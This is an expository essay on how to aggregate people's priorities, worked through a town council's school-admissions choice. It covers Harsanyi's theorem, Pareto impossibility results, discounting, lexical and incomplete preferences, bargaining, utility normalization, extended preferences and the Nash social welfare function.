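Suppose the council is considering a new admissions system, and nobody knows whether it will mainly increase fairness or parents' freedom. If it increases freedom, Ana gains 10 points and Ben loses 15. If it increases fairness, Ana loses 15 and Ben gains 10. Ana is 90 per cent sure it will increase freedom, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15, or 7.5 points. Ben is 90 per cent sure it will increase fairness, so he also expects to gain 7.5 points.

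Both of them want the new system, but with equal multipliers it lowers the sum of their utilities by 5 points whichever way it turns out. If the council goes by that sum, it will reject the system whatever probabilities it uses. Under the Pareto condition, it should adopt the system because everybody wants it.

Unequal multipliers can remove the conflict in this case, but the economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that they can't remove it in general without making someone a dictator. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) restates his result. Suppose that nobody's beliefs or values are a mathematical combination of other people's, and that the group follows unanimous preferences and maximises expected utility. Then the group must take its values from one person and its probabilities from one person. The paper also shows that if people's values are close enough, a group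 without a dictator can come close to satisfying all the conditions. But *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the Pareto condition still forces the group to ignore some people, even when the group's preferences are formed in a more flexible way.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, blames the Pareto condition. Ana and Ben agree on what to do, but each thinks the other is probably wrong about what will happen. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an observer no reason to follow their shared preference. It can arise even when nobody is irrational. For example, everyone might want a new motorway to take a certain route while disagreeing about what it will do and which effects are good. On his view, a preference is only as good as the reasons for it, so a defensible Pareto condition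 would also depend on those reasons.

He seems right about cases like Ana and Ben's. To combine people's priorities, we should first settle on one set of probabilities and then ask what each person would prefer given them, as Pitis also suggests. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again. Tomasik gives a reason to treat facts and values differently: other people's beliefs are evidence about a world we all share, while their desires needn't change ours. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the probabilities. A council that tells residents what they would want if they knew what it knows may be mistaken, and residents who all support a policy it is about to take away will want to know why it is so confident.

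### People who discount the future differently

Two people can agree about probabilities and still disagree about how much the future matters. Pitis shows what goes wrong with an example about work and play. Suppose an agent has two objectives. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by only a tenth. Here are the values today of four plans:

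| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But if the agent repeats the calculation the next day, the best plan is again to play for one day. An agent that does this every morning plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table, although neither objective is odd on its own.

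To follow its original plan, the agent has to remember when it made the plan. On the second day, play should count for half as much as it did at the start, and work for nine tenths as much. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent works. Pitis proves that some memory of this kind is unavoidable if people may have any discount rates. Unless the value of an action can depend on the past as well as the present (the "non-Markovian" of his title), no combined preference can meet all four of his requirements, which are to have a utility function, respect Pareto indifference, give every objective some influence and stay consistent over time. If one person is indifferent between two plans and another isn't, the group has to discount the difference at the second person's rate. By the same argument, it has to use the first person's rate when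 the roles are reversed, and it can't do both.

Remembering the original plan disadvantages whoever is less patient. After ten days of following it, play has less than 0.3 per cent of its initial weight relative to work. If work and play stood for two people, the impatient person's preferences would by then hardly affect the group's choices. We could restore the weights every morning, but then the procrastination would return. An agreed discount rate would also solve the problem, just as agreed probabilities do, and Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct rate. A correct rate seems harder to find than correct probabilities, because we can check a forecast against evidence, but it isn't clear what could show that someone is too impatient.

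### Priorities that outrank all others

Maya thinks it is always worse for the council to lie to parents than to run bad schools. She prefers good, honest schools to mediocre, honest ones, but she would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of a lie to get them. This breaks the condition that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one, so no ordinary utility function can represent her preferences. Suppose we score good schools 10 points above mediocre ones and a lie 10 million points below mediocre ones. She should then accept any chance of a lie smaller than about one in a million. A larger penalty for lying would lower that chance, but never to zero.

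We can instead describe Maya's preferences with a pair of numbers, one for lies and one for everything else, where the second matters only when two options tie on the first. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a very general version of Harsanyi's theorem that covers preferences like hers. In a finite population, the group's ranking is still based on a sum, but the sum adds positions in an abstract space. That space may have several dimensions, and some positions in it may not be comparable.

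The more general sum leaves an awkward choice about how to combine Maya's preferences with those of someone like Ana, who thinks lying is bad but would accept some of it in exchange for better schools. Maya ranks her objection to lying infinitely far above her ordinary concerns, such as class sizes. If the council trades those ordinary concerns against Ana's at some finite rate, it must rank Maya's objection to lying above all of Ana's concerns. One resident in a town of thousands could then rule out every policy with any risk of a lie. If the council instead trades Maya's objection to lying against Ana's concerns at a finite rate, Maya's opinions about class sizes count only as tie-breakers.

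Few people are as strict as Maya, since almost anything a council does carries some tiny risk that an official will lie. Someone who calls a value absolute may mean only that nobody is likely to offer her enough to compromise it. Tomasik mentions research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on "sacred values", which people become less willing to compromise when offered money but are more willing to compromise in return for another sacred value. Such a person may have a rate of exchange between some of her values even though she refuses to trade any of them for money.

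### People who haven't made up their minds

Suppose Ben becomes unsure of his 30, 65 and 5 points for freedom, fairness and loyalty, and thinks 60, 35 and 5 might be right instead. With his original weights, the lottery beats parental choice by 68.5 to 47.5. With the new ones, parental choice wins by 65.5 to 50.5. He now can't say whether one is better or they are equally good, but he is sure both are better than favouring families with long ties.

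Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent such a person by a set of utility functions. He prefers one option to another only if all the functions in the set agree. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed in 2015 that under the usual Pareto condition, each utility function the group uses must be a weighted sum of functions from its members' sets. But the group may discard as many of these sums as it likes. The council could keep only Ben's original weights, add them to Ana's, and announce by 122.5 to 113.5 that the lottery is better, even though Ana thinks it is worse and Ben is undecided.

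Kurata and Nakamura therefore propose another condition, Pareto*. If no member thinks that one option is at least as good as another, the group mustn't think so either. The council would then have to prefer parental choice or reserve judgement. They prove that if everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way under all their utility functions, Pareto* holds exactly when every combination of the members' utility functions has a weighted sum in the group's own set. A group that satisfies both conditions must reflect its members' doubts, so if they are all undecided in the same way, the group is too.

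Respecting people's doubts is much harder when they are unsure about the facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that in a group that satisfies both conditions, either everyone whose values count shares the same definite probabilities, or one person dictates the group's values and beliefs. Even when the facts are agreed, adding preferences faithfully can leave the council with no answer when it has to assign the school places.

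### Adding preferences and serving both sides

Even when two sets of preferences can be added together, maximising the sum may be a bad deal for one of the parties. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in those ecosystems. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally strong, fighting gives each an expected value of 50. But the welfarists could start by reducing the populations the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that such a deal might be worth 60 to each side.

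He draws the possible compromises as a curve that bulges outwards, because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. One formula he uses is

E = 100 − A² / 100

where A is the value to the animal welfarists and E is the value to the ecologists. With equal multipliers, the total is highest when A is 50 and E is 75. The ecologists gain 25 compared with fighting, and the welfarists gain nothing. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, they would expect 80 from it and would reject this supposedly best outcome.

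Tomasik instead uses a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which is the outcome that maximises the product of each side's gain over what it would expect from a fight. When the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, this gives about 34 to the welfarists and 88 to the ecologists, so both do better than by fighting. Maximising a sum would give the same outcome if the welfarists' multiplier were 0.68 and the ecologists' were 1. But we would be choosing those multipliers to match the balance of power, and Tomasik admits that such bargains favour the strong whether or not they deserve it.

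For some pairs of values, the curve is a straight line. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, and each values its product in direct proportion to the resources that go into it. Tomasik treats each side's values as an arrow whose length shows the side's power, and considers adding the two arrows to find a compromise. The resulting arrow points towards two parts paperclips and one part staples, so paperclips get two thirds of the resources. If both products take the same resources to make, maximising the corresponding weighted sum produces only paperclips, because each unit of resources adds twice as much to the total when it becomes a paperclip. Splitting the resources two to one is fairer, but it gives neither side more than it would expect from a fight that the paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of winning.

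Value can also grow faster than resources. Someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half, because half the matter would produce only a quarter of the value.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that trade between moral views works well when people care about different things. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might build a society whose members have plenty of both. Ana and Ben could make a smaller trade if she cared most about choice in secondary schools and he cared most about fairness in primary schools. Trade works badly when each group wants as many resources as possible for its own very specific purpose. People with similar values can then be worse trading partners than people with different ones. For example, two people who both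 value worship, but of rival gods, have little to offer each other, though either might make a good bargain with an environmentalist.

Forethought also warns that bargaining invites threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays. Even if the animal lover pays and the animals are safe, he may think the world is worse than if the other person had never existed. A weighted sum does better here, because carrying out the threat would hurt the animal lover without in itself benefiting the person who made it, and so would lower any sum with positive multipliers.

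## How can one person's priorities be put on the same scale as another's?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the multipliers. To set them, we need to know how many of Ana's points are worth one of Chloe's. We can't learn this from their choices, because doubling all of Ana's utilities doubles her influence without changing which choices we predict she'll make.

More choices of the same kind don't put two people's priorities on the same scale. Suppose Ana would pay $300 to get parental choice instead of the policy favouring long ties, and Chloe would pay $100 to get the reverse. Ana may care more about schools, or she may care less about money because she is richer. If we counted hours of campaigning instead, we would have to know how much an hour matters to each of them. According to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic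 comparisons*, two people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

Yet we make such comparisons all the time. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of a man who donates $5 towards a mosquito net because he is sure he will lose far less than a child will gain. Few people would call his belief meaningless, but it is hard to say what makes it true.

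### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

The simplest rule gives each person's worst option 0 and her best option 1, and puts everything else in proportion between them:

scaled utility of x = (U(x) − lowest U) / (highest U − lowest U)

Economists use the name "relative utilitarianism" for ranking options by the sum of these scaled utilities. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived the rule from a set of general conditions in 1999. For Ana, the lottery's score of 54 becomes (54 − 24) / (66 − 24), or about 0.71, which is the same five sevenths that we found by asking her about gambles. The whole town looks like this:

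| | P (parents choose) | Q (lottery) | R (long ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Total | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.00 |

The lottery still wins, but parental choice now beats long ties, which came second when we added the unscaled scores. In that sum, Chloe's preference for long ties over parental choice outweighed Ana's and Ben's opposite preferences together. After scaling, Chloe's and Ana's preferences are each worth 1 and cancel out, so Ben's puts parental choice ahead. Chloe's scaled utilities also stay the same whether she starts with 100 points or 120, and even if she moves half of them to piety, on which the policies don't differ.

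Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from a principle about conflicts between two people. They measure the strength of a preference in chances of getting one's best option instead of one's worst. Since the lottery is as good for Ana as five chances in seven of parental choice, her preference for parental choice over the lottery has a strength of two sevenths. Now suppose that Ana and Ben disagree about two gambles, that their preferences are equally strong by this measure, and that nobody else minds. Karni and Weymark require the group to be indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximises a weighted sum, so if Ana would gain 0.2 from the first gamble and Ben would lose 0.2,

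0.2 × a − 0.2 × b = 0

and their multipliers, a and b, must be equal. The same argument works for every other pair of people. It requires that each person cares about some choice between gambles that leaves everyone else indifferent. Three school policies are too few for that in our town, but a council that also had to decide about parks and buses would probably face such choices.

The principle is impartial only if scaling everyone's preferences from 0 to 1 is the right way to measure their strength. A zealot and someone who hardly minds would both give their favourite policy 1 and their least favourite 0. Karni and Weymark choose to treat people as if they had the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do, and quote Robbins, who thought this assumption rested on ethics, not science. That is a reasonable way to make decisions for a town, but it doesn't show whose preference is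 stronger.

### Which options set the ends of the scale?

Which options are best and worst depends on the set we consider. Peitler and Schlag defend two versions of the rule, one that scales utilities over the options actually available and one that uses every possible option. Each version gives up one of Arrow's demands. With only the available options, we can ignore what people think about the others, but our ranking of two policies may change when a third drops out. Using every possible option prevents this, but the ranking then depends on preferences about things that nobody can have.

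Peitler and Schlag give much the same argument for equal multipliers in both versions. They add an imaginary policy for each resident, one that she thinks best and everyone else thinks worst. These policies differ only in whom they favour, so a group that treats people alike should be indifferent among them. Each scores 1 for one resident and 0 for the rest, so the group can be indifferent only if all the multipliers are equal. Adding the imaginary policies doesn't change anyone's scale, so Peitler and Schlag hold that it shouldn't change how the group ranks the real ones.

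The two versions give different results for David Pearce's kindergarten, where four children can have one extra toy each if a fifth child is left to die. If we scale over only the two available options, each of the four gives 1 to the outcome with the extra toy and the fifth gives 1 to being cured, so letting the child die wins by 4 to 1. The cure won earlier because we scaled over all possible options, including those in which one of the other children dies.

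With only two options, scaling over the available options always gives the same result as a majority vote, because everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. Majority cycles can therefore return if a council decides between two policies at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method of this kind that scales separately for each decision can produce such cycles. Scaling this way also treats every decision as equally important to everyone who isn't indifferent. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman object that Kate may care far more than John about which flavour of ice cream they get, and that we could never say so if ice cream flavours were the only options.

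Scaling over all possible options avoids these problems. Suppose the possible policies in our town include one that fully achieves freedom, fairness and loyalty and one that achieves none of them. Every resident scores these at 100 and 0, so scaling divides the original scores by 100, and long ties returns to second place, ahead of parental choice by 1.38 to 1.35. Giving everyone 100 points was therefore already equivalent to scaling from 0 to 1 over every policy we could describe.

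A single new option can reverse a ranking, as Karni and Weymark acknowledge. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth policy, with complete freedom, complete fairness and no loyalty. Ana scores it at 100, Ben at 95 and Chloe at 10. With all four policies on the scale, the new one comes first. Long ties also moves ahead of parental choice, by 1.00 to 0.98, even though nobody has changed their mind about either policy.

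Deciding what counts as possible is also hard. If Ana's scale has to include the worst thing that could ever happen to her, then the more she fears torture, the longer her scale will be. A change in school admissions will then count for less on that scale, and she will have less influence over admissions.

Peitler and Schlag apply the broader version to a firm that can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. They measure each buyer's benefit as the most that buyer would have paid, minus the price. Separate prices give students a benefit of $10,000 and adults $61,250. A single price gives students $2,500 and adults $80,000, which is a higher total in dollars. If the product were free, students would gain $40,000 and adults $245,000. As fractions of these maximums, the students' benefit falls from 0.25 to 0.06 under the single price, while the adults' rises from 0.25 to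 0.33. 0-to-1 scaling therefore favours separate prices if the groups are equally large.

This amounts to counting a student's dollar as about six of an adult's, which may be right if the students are poor. But the factor of six comes only from how much each group would gain if the product were free, so it would be the same if the students were rich and not very interested in the product.

### Why a weight needs a range

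The weights within one person's scale also depend on the range of outcomes considered. Ana's 60 points for freedom are what she would gain if freedom rose from 0 to 1. Suppose the policies under discussion range from 0.8 to 0.9 on freedom and from 0.3 to 0.9 on fairness. Freedom can then change her score by at most 6 points, and fairness by at most 24. If we relabel the lowest and highest available levels of each as 0 and 1 and ask her to divide 100 points again, she should give 20 to freedom and 80 to fairness. She now appears to care four times as much about fairness as about freedom, though her preferences haven't changed.

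In general, when we change the ranges,

new weight = 100 × (old weight × new range) / (sum of old weight × new range over all values)

where each range is the part of the old scale, from 0 to 1, that the new scale covers.

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, therefore ask about specific changes. They might ask Ana to imagine a policy that has the lowest level of every value and say which value she would most like to raise to its highest level. Then they ask how much raising each of the others to its highest level would be worth compared with that. A survey question like "How important is freedom to you?" doesn't specify how large a change in freedom to consider. One person may answer with dictatorship in mind and another with a choice between two good schools, and their answers will look comparable when they aren't.

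The choice of range can also affect whether a weight falls below a cut-off. If the available policies differed by only 0.1 in loyalty, but by as much as they do now in freedom and fairness, Chloe's weights of 1, 9 and 90 would become about 5, 36 and 60. Her weight on fairness would rise from 9 to 36, so with a cut-off of 10 we would say that she cares about fairness in this new decision but not in the original one. Only a weight of exactly zero stays the same whatever range we choose.

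### Giving everyone the same variance

0-to-1 scaling uses only each person's best and worst options to set their scale. Suppose the town has ten policies to choose from. Nina thinks that five are acceptable and five aren't, and she sees little difference between policies in the same group. Oscar loves one policy, hates another and places the other eight close together in the middle. If they disagree over two of those eight, Nina's preference will often count for almost a full point, while Oscar's will count for almost nothing.

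Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose to equalise the variance of people's utilities instead, which means using

scaled utility of x = (U(x) − mean U) / (standard deviation of U)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. On a scale from 0 to 1, Nina's utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.5 and Oscar's about 0.22. Compared with 0-to-1 scaling, the new rule more than doubles his influence relative to hers. In our town, it gives totals of 0.98 for the lottery, 0.15 for parental choice and −1.13 for long ties, which is the same ranking that 0-to-1 scaling over the three policies gives.

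Their main concern is a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to an absolutist theory on which every act is either permitted or forbidden, and all lies are forbidden. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If we scale both theories from 0 to 1, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would have to tell the truth even if she gave the absolutist theory only a 0.000001 per cent chance. Equalising the theories' variance instead reduces the influence of those that put nearly everything at one extreme or the other.

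Defenders of equal variance argue that scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance gives everyone an equal say. Someone who gives every option the same number has no effect on how the options rank when utilities are added up. We can therefore measure a person's say by how far her utilities are from the nearest set of equal numbers. If we treat the utilities as coordinates and use straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say requires equal variance. But if we use the largest single difference, equal say requires everyone's utilities to have the same range, as in 0-to-1 scaling. If we add up the differences, it requires everyone's average distance from her median to be the same. The argument therefore supports equal variance only if there is a reason to prefer straight-line distance.

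A second argument for equal variance is based on voting. Suppose we give one voter slightly more influence without knowing what the others want. Sometimes this will change the decision, and she will gain by her own standards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that equal variance is the only rule that makes the expected gain the same for everyone when we measure gains on the scale we use for the decision. A different rule follows if we count only how often she changes the decision, and not how much she gains.

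Sen had earlier argued that 0-to-1 scaling was one of many equally symmetrical rules. Another sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes the utilities of all her options add up to 1. This rule looks symmetrical too, but it gives more influence to someone who loves one option and cares little for the rest than to someone who hates one option and is content with the rest, although their utilities are mirror images.

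A weakness of equal variance, which 0-to-1 scaling avoids, is that adding near-duplicate options changes how people's priorities are scaled. If the council lists five slightly different versions of the lottery, everyone's mean and standard deviation will change, even if their best and worst policies stay the same. To apply equal variance, we therefore have to decide how much each option on the list counts.

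### Imagining being someone else

We often compare people by putting ourselves in their place, and in the 1950s Harsanyi made a theory out of this habit. We could ask Ben whether he would rather be Ana, with her preferences, under parental choice, or Chloe, with hers, under the lottery. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences. If Ben's answers meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, they give him a utility function V that covers both women's lives. We can then measure their preferences on one scale:

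strength of Ana's preference for P over R = V(being Ana under P) − V(being Ana under R)

strength of Chloe's preference for R over P = V(being Chloe under R) − V(being Chloe under P)

The question may seem absurd, since Ben can't be either of them. Greaves and Lederman reply that people already have beliefs about who they are. The philosopher John Perry described knowing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar before he realised it was him. When he found out, he learned something about his own place in the world. We can also have preferences about who we are, and we can prefer things we know are impossible, as someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be well.

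A more troubling problem is that people give different answers. Harsanyi thought they would agree if we described the lives fully enough, including the causes of each person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reject this with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more. Even if Olga knows exactly what makes bankers love money, she may prefer being a scholar who loves scholarship to being a banker who loves banking. Neil may know just as much and prefer the reverse.

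We would therefore have to combine people's extended preferences, which is the kind of problem we were trying to solve. In their paper on aggregating them, Greaves and Lederman prove that under conditions similar to Arrow's, every individual has a veto, so if one person would rather be an average Roman slave than Queen Victoria, we can't conclude that Victoria was better off. They suggest dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives. But if we do this by scoring each life by its place in a person's ranking, we might as well have scored ordinary preferences that way from the start.

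Extended preferences can also conflict with what people want for themselves. Greaves and Lederman consider two possible worlds, w and z, and two people who both prefer w for themselves. Call them Olga and Neil. Suppose everyone would rather be Olga in z than Neil in w, and would rather be Neil in z than Olga in w. If we respect each person's wishes about her own life as well as everyone's unanimous preferences, then

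Olga in w is better off than Olga in z, who is better off than Neil in w, who is better off than Neil in z, who is better off than Olga in w

which is impossible. We could avoid the circle by overriding what people want for themselves, but the theory was supposed to define well-being by those wants. We could say that lives are comparable only where all rational and informed people agree, but in a large country somebody would disagree about almost any pair. Or we could define rational people as those whose preferences match the facts about who is better off. But the theory says that those facts depend on rational preferences, so the definition would be circular.

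The method has a further drawback for moral priorities, because it compares how good lives are for the people who live them. Ana has no children, so Ben may find that being her would be almost equally pleasant under any admissions policy, however strongly she objects to the lottery on moral grounds.

### Do gambles measure strength, and can people share a unit?

Scaling from 0 to 1 and equalizing variance both keep the proportions within each person's scale and change only its length. Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi also applies to these proportions, because a person's ranking of gambles doesn't determine them. Expected utilities represent that ranking, but if none of them is negative, squaring each gamble's expected utility changes the proportions and keeps the same ranking.

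The difference matters when we add people's utilities. Suppose the group is only Ana and Chloe, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and equal multipliers. Parental choice and long ties each total 1. A coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to each woman, so it also totals 1, and the group is indifferent among all three. But if the squares are the true measure of strength, the coin toss is worth only 0.25 to each, or 0.5 in total, while the other two options still total 1. The group's ranking of gambles would then be coherent, but it would not maximise the total strength of its members' preferences. People's choices fit both sets of numbers, so we need another reason to use the original ones before we can call Harsanyi's sum utilitarian.

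Karni and Weymark make the moral judgement that chances of one's best option are the right measure for comparing people. They note that these numbers are natural and simple to calculate with. They add that if two people's opposed preferences are equally strong, they stay equally strong when we mix the options to bring them closer together. They admit that all these reasons are contentious.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a measuring unit outside people's preferences. Money is the simplest case. If an extra dollar always adds the same amount to a person's utility, however much she already has, we can measure her other preferences in dollars. Caradonna and Raines extend this idea to any repeatable change in the state of society. Let φₜ(x) be outcome x after t units of the change. Zero units leave x as it was, and adding two units and then three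 is the same as adding five. The change is a unit for the utility function U if

U(φₜ(x)) = U(x) + t

whenever the change is feasible. People's utilities are comparable if the same change is a unit for all of them.

Our residents' unscaled scores pass this test. Because everyone has 100 points, raising freedom, fairness and loyalty by 0.01 each raises everyone's score by 1. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner should add comparable utilities if she satisfies the strong Pareto condition, treats people alike, uses only differences in utility and ranks any two options without regard to the others.

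But the residents could share other units. If the unit is 0.01 of fairness alone, it adds 0.40 to Ana's score, 0.65 to Ben's and 0.09 to Chloe's, so we divide each person's scores by that person's number. The totals become about 478 for parental choice, 534 for the lottery and 1,038 for long ties. Chloe's scores now dominate the totals because she cares so little about fairness that it would take a lot of it to make up for any loss of loyalty. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are available, we need further economic or moral reasons to choose one.

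People can share a unit only if, at every outcome, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Sometimes no such change exists. Dan and Ella can't share a unit because they want exactly opposite things, so any change that raises one's utility lowers the other's. Ana, Ben and Chloe can't share one either if the only possible changes are shifts of probability among the three school policies, because any shift that raises both Ana's and Ben's utility lowers Chloe's.

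The theory is a partial reply to Sen and Weymark. Caradonna and Raines consider gambles over sums of money, where everyone prefers more money to less. Moving a fixed amount of probability from the smallest prize to the largest is a shared unit, and using it amounts to 0-to-1 scaling. Other fixed shifts that everyone welcomes lead to Harsanyi's sum with other multipliers. If we instead multiply the chances of every prize except the smallest by the same factor, we have to add the logarithms of people's utilities, which ranks options as the product rule does. When people's preferences are varied enough, the only shared units are these two kinds and mixtures of them. The squares don't share any unit, so we have a reason to reject them that doesn't depend on taste.

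This improves on calling the original numbers natural, but it still allows both the numbers and their logarithms. A shared unit also doesn't show that people care equally about it. A dollar is the same unit for a rich woman and a poor one, but it can matter much more to the poor one. Caradonna and Raines say that their utilities needn't match anyone's actual feelings.

The theory can still change a policy decision. In one example, a government can tax either of two goods to raise the same revenue. One of three households is twice as rich as each of the others and spends 80 per cent of its income on the first good. If we add the households' losses in money at fixed reference prices, taxing the first good costs 1.55 and taxing the second costs 1.31, which favours taxing the second. But the three money measures have no common unit. All three households can share a different unit, a proportional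 increase in everything a household consumes. In that unit, the costs are 0.65 and 0.88, so the government should tax the first good. A dollar lost by the richer household then counts for half as much as a dollar lost by either of the others.

### The jump at indifference

Suppose a fourth resident, Petra, gives 99.99 points to piety and 0.01 to loyalty. The three school policies don't differ in piety, so her scores for them differ by only 0.007 points. Scaling her scores from 0 to 1 over the three policies gives long ties a 1 and each of the others a 0. Long ties then beats the lottery by 2.00 to 1.79, so Petra changes the town's decision even though she hardly cares which policy it picks.

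If Petra moves her last hundredth of a point to piety, her highest and lowest scores are equal, and we would have to divide zero by zero to scale them. Peitler and Schlag give a completely indifferent person 0 for every option, so the lottery wins by 1.79 to 1.00. If she instead gives loyalty −0.01 points, the lottery wins by 2.79 to 1.00.

Equalising the variance has the same effect. With Petra's tiny preference for loyalty, long ties beats the lottery by 0.28 to 0.27, and without it the lottery wins easily. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat complete indifference as a special case and correctly point out that it doesn't matter how we scale a theory that ranks all options equally. But this problem arises when people are almost indifferent.

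We can't remove the jump by choosing a different number for people who are indifferent. A slight liking for loyalty puts long ties a full point above the lottery on Petra's scale, and a slight dislike puts it a full point below. Any gap we choose for exact indifference will be at least a point away from one of these. Any rule that gives the same influence to everyone who has a preference, however weak, will have such a jump.

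If we scale over all possible policies, the jump affects fewer people. Petra's concern for piety then sets the length of her scale, and her preference about schools counts for only 0.00007. But someone who finds all possible outcomes nearly equal would still have as much influence as a fanatic. Extended preferences avoid the jump, because Ben can say that being Petra would be almost the same under any of the policies.

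If we measure everyone's preferences in a shared unit, such as fairness, we divide each person's scores by a number proportional to the points she gives that unit. As those points approach zero, her influence grows without limit, and at zero we can't measure her preferences in that unit at all.

Adding the same 10 points to each person's range before dividing her scores by it might smooth out the jump, but this makes sense only if a point means the same for Petra as for Chloe, which is what we were trying to find out. With the added points, Petra's preference for long ties over the lottery would count for 0.0007, and Chloe's preference for long ties over parental choice would count for 0.86.

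## What does zero mean, and where could a cut-off be placed?

Zero can mean three things in a sum of priorities. Ana gives loyalty a weight of zero, so loyalty makes no difference to how she ranks policies. Her utility for the policy favouring long ties is also zero, but only because the 0-to-1 scale assigns zero to her least favourite option. And a person has zero influence if she is indifferent between all the policies, or if the group sets her multiplier at zero. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* allows multipliers of zero, so a group can maximise the kind of weighted sum the paper studies while ignoring some members.

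None of these zeros implies another. If we add 1,000 to all of Ana's utilities, none of them will be near zero, but the differences between them stay the same, so her weight on loyalty is still zero. Chloe's scaled utility for parental choice is zero, yet she objects to that policy more than to any other. If the council gave her a multiplier of zero, it would ignore her no matter how many points she gave to loyalty.

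People who propose a cut-off want to treat small weights on values as zero, so that "sharing a value" means something. If we also apply the cut-off when summing people's weights, it can take away a person's influence. Someone who spreads her 100 points evenly over eleven values gives each of them about 9.1. A cut-off of 10 would set all eleven weights to zero, so she would contribute nothing to the sum.

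### A sum needs a unit and a product needs a zero point

For a fixed group of people, a weighted sum needs a common unit but no zero point. Caradonna and Raines express this as a condition that the group's ranking must stay the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by one positive number and then shift each person's utilities by any amount, which can differ from person to person.

If we multiply people's utilities together instead of adding them, we need a zero point but no common unit. For our three residents, the product is

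N(x) = (U_Ana(x) − o_Ana) × (U_Ben(x) − o_Ben) × (U_Chloe(x) − o_Chloe)

where each o is that person's utility for an outcome called the origin. Economists call this rule the Nash social welfare function, because it resembles Nash's bargaining solution, with the origin in place of what each side would expect from a fight. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, made it a "fundamental assumption" that there is an origin that is one of the worst states for everybody. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes their example, in which "all the members of the society die".

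Suppose the origin in our town is a policy that achieves no freedom, fairness or loyalty, so every resident scores it at 0. The product of their scores is about 67,700 for parental choice, 97,700 for the lottery and 60,400 for long ties. The lottery wins, as it does in the sum, but parental choice moves ahead of long ties. If Chloe gets 120 points instead of 100, all three products rise by a fifth and the ranking stays the same. In the sum, those extra points made long ties the winner.

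The choice of units doesn't affect which option has the higher product, because only proportional changes matter. When the town moves from parental choice to the lottery, Ana's utility falls to nine elevenths of what it was and Chloe's rises to eleven ninths. These changes cancel, so Ben's gain makes the lottery's product higher.

But a proportion depends on where we start counting. Suppose Chloe's utility for the origin is 20, not 0. Her scores above it are then 1.6, 6.4 and 63.9. The products become about 5,000, 23,700 and 46,000, so long ties wins even though Chloe hasn't changed her mind about anything.

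If the origin is a catastrophe far below every policy, the product behaves almost like a sum. If everyone's utility for the catastrophe is −1,000, the lottery comes first, long ties second and parental choice third, as when we added the scores. A gain of 10 points then increases each resident's factor in the product by about 1 per cent. If Chloe's utility for the catastrophe were −2,000, the same gain would increase her factor by only half a per cent, and she would have about half as much influence as the others. Choosing the zero point therefore has much the same effect as choosing multipliers, and is just as hard to justify.

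Engineers who design systems for competing users are still drawn to measures that don't depend on units. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) studies the "price of anarchy", a measure of how much a group loses when each member pursues only her own goals. In one of its games, rescaling a single player's utility changes this measure if it is based on the sum of the players' utilities, but not if it is based on their product.

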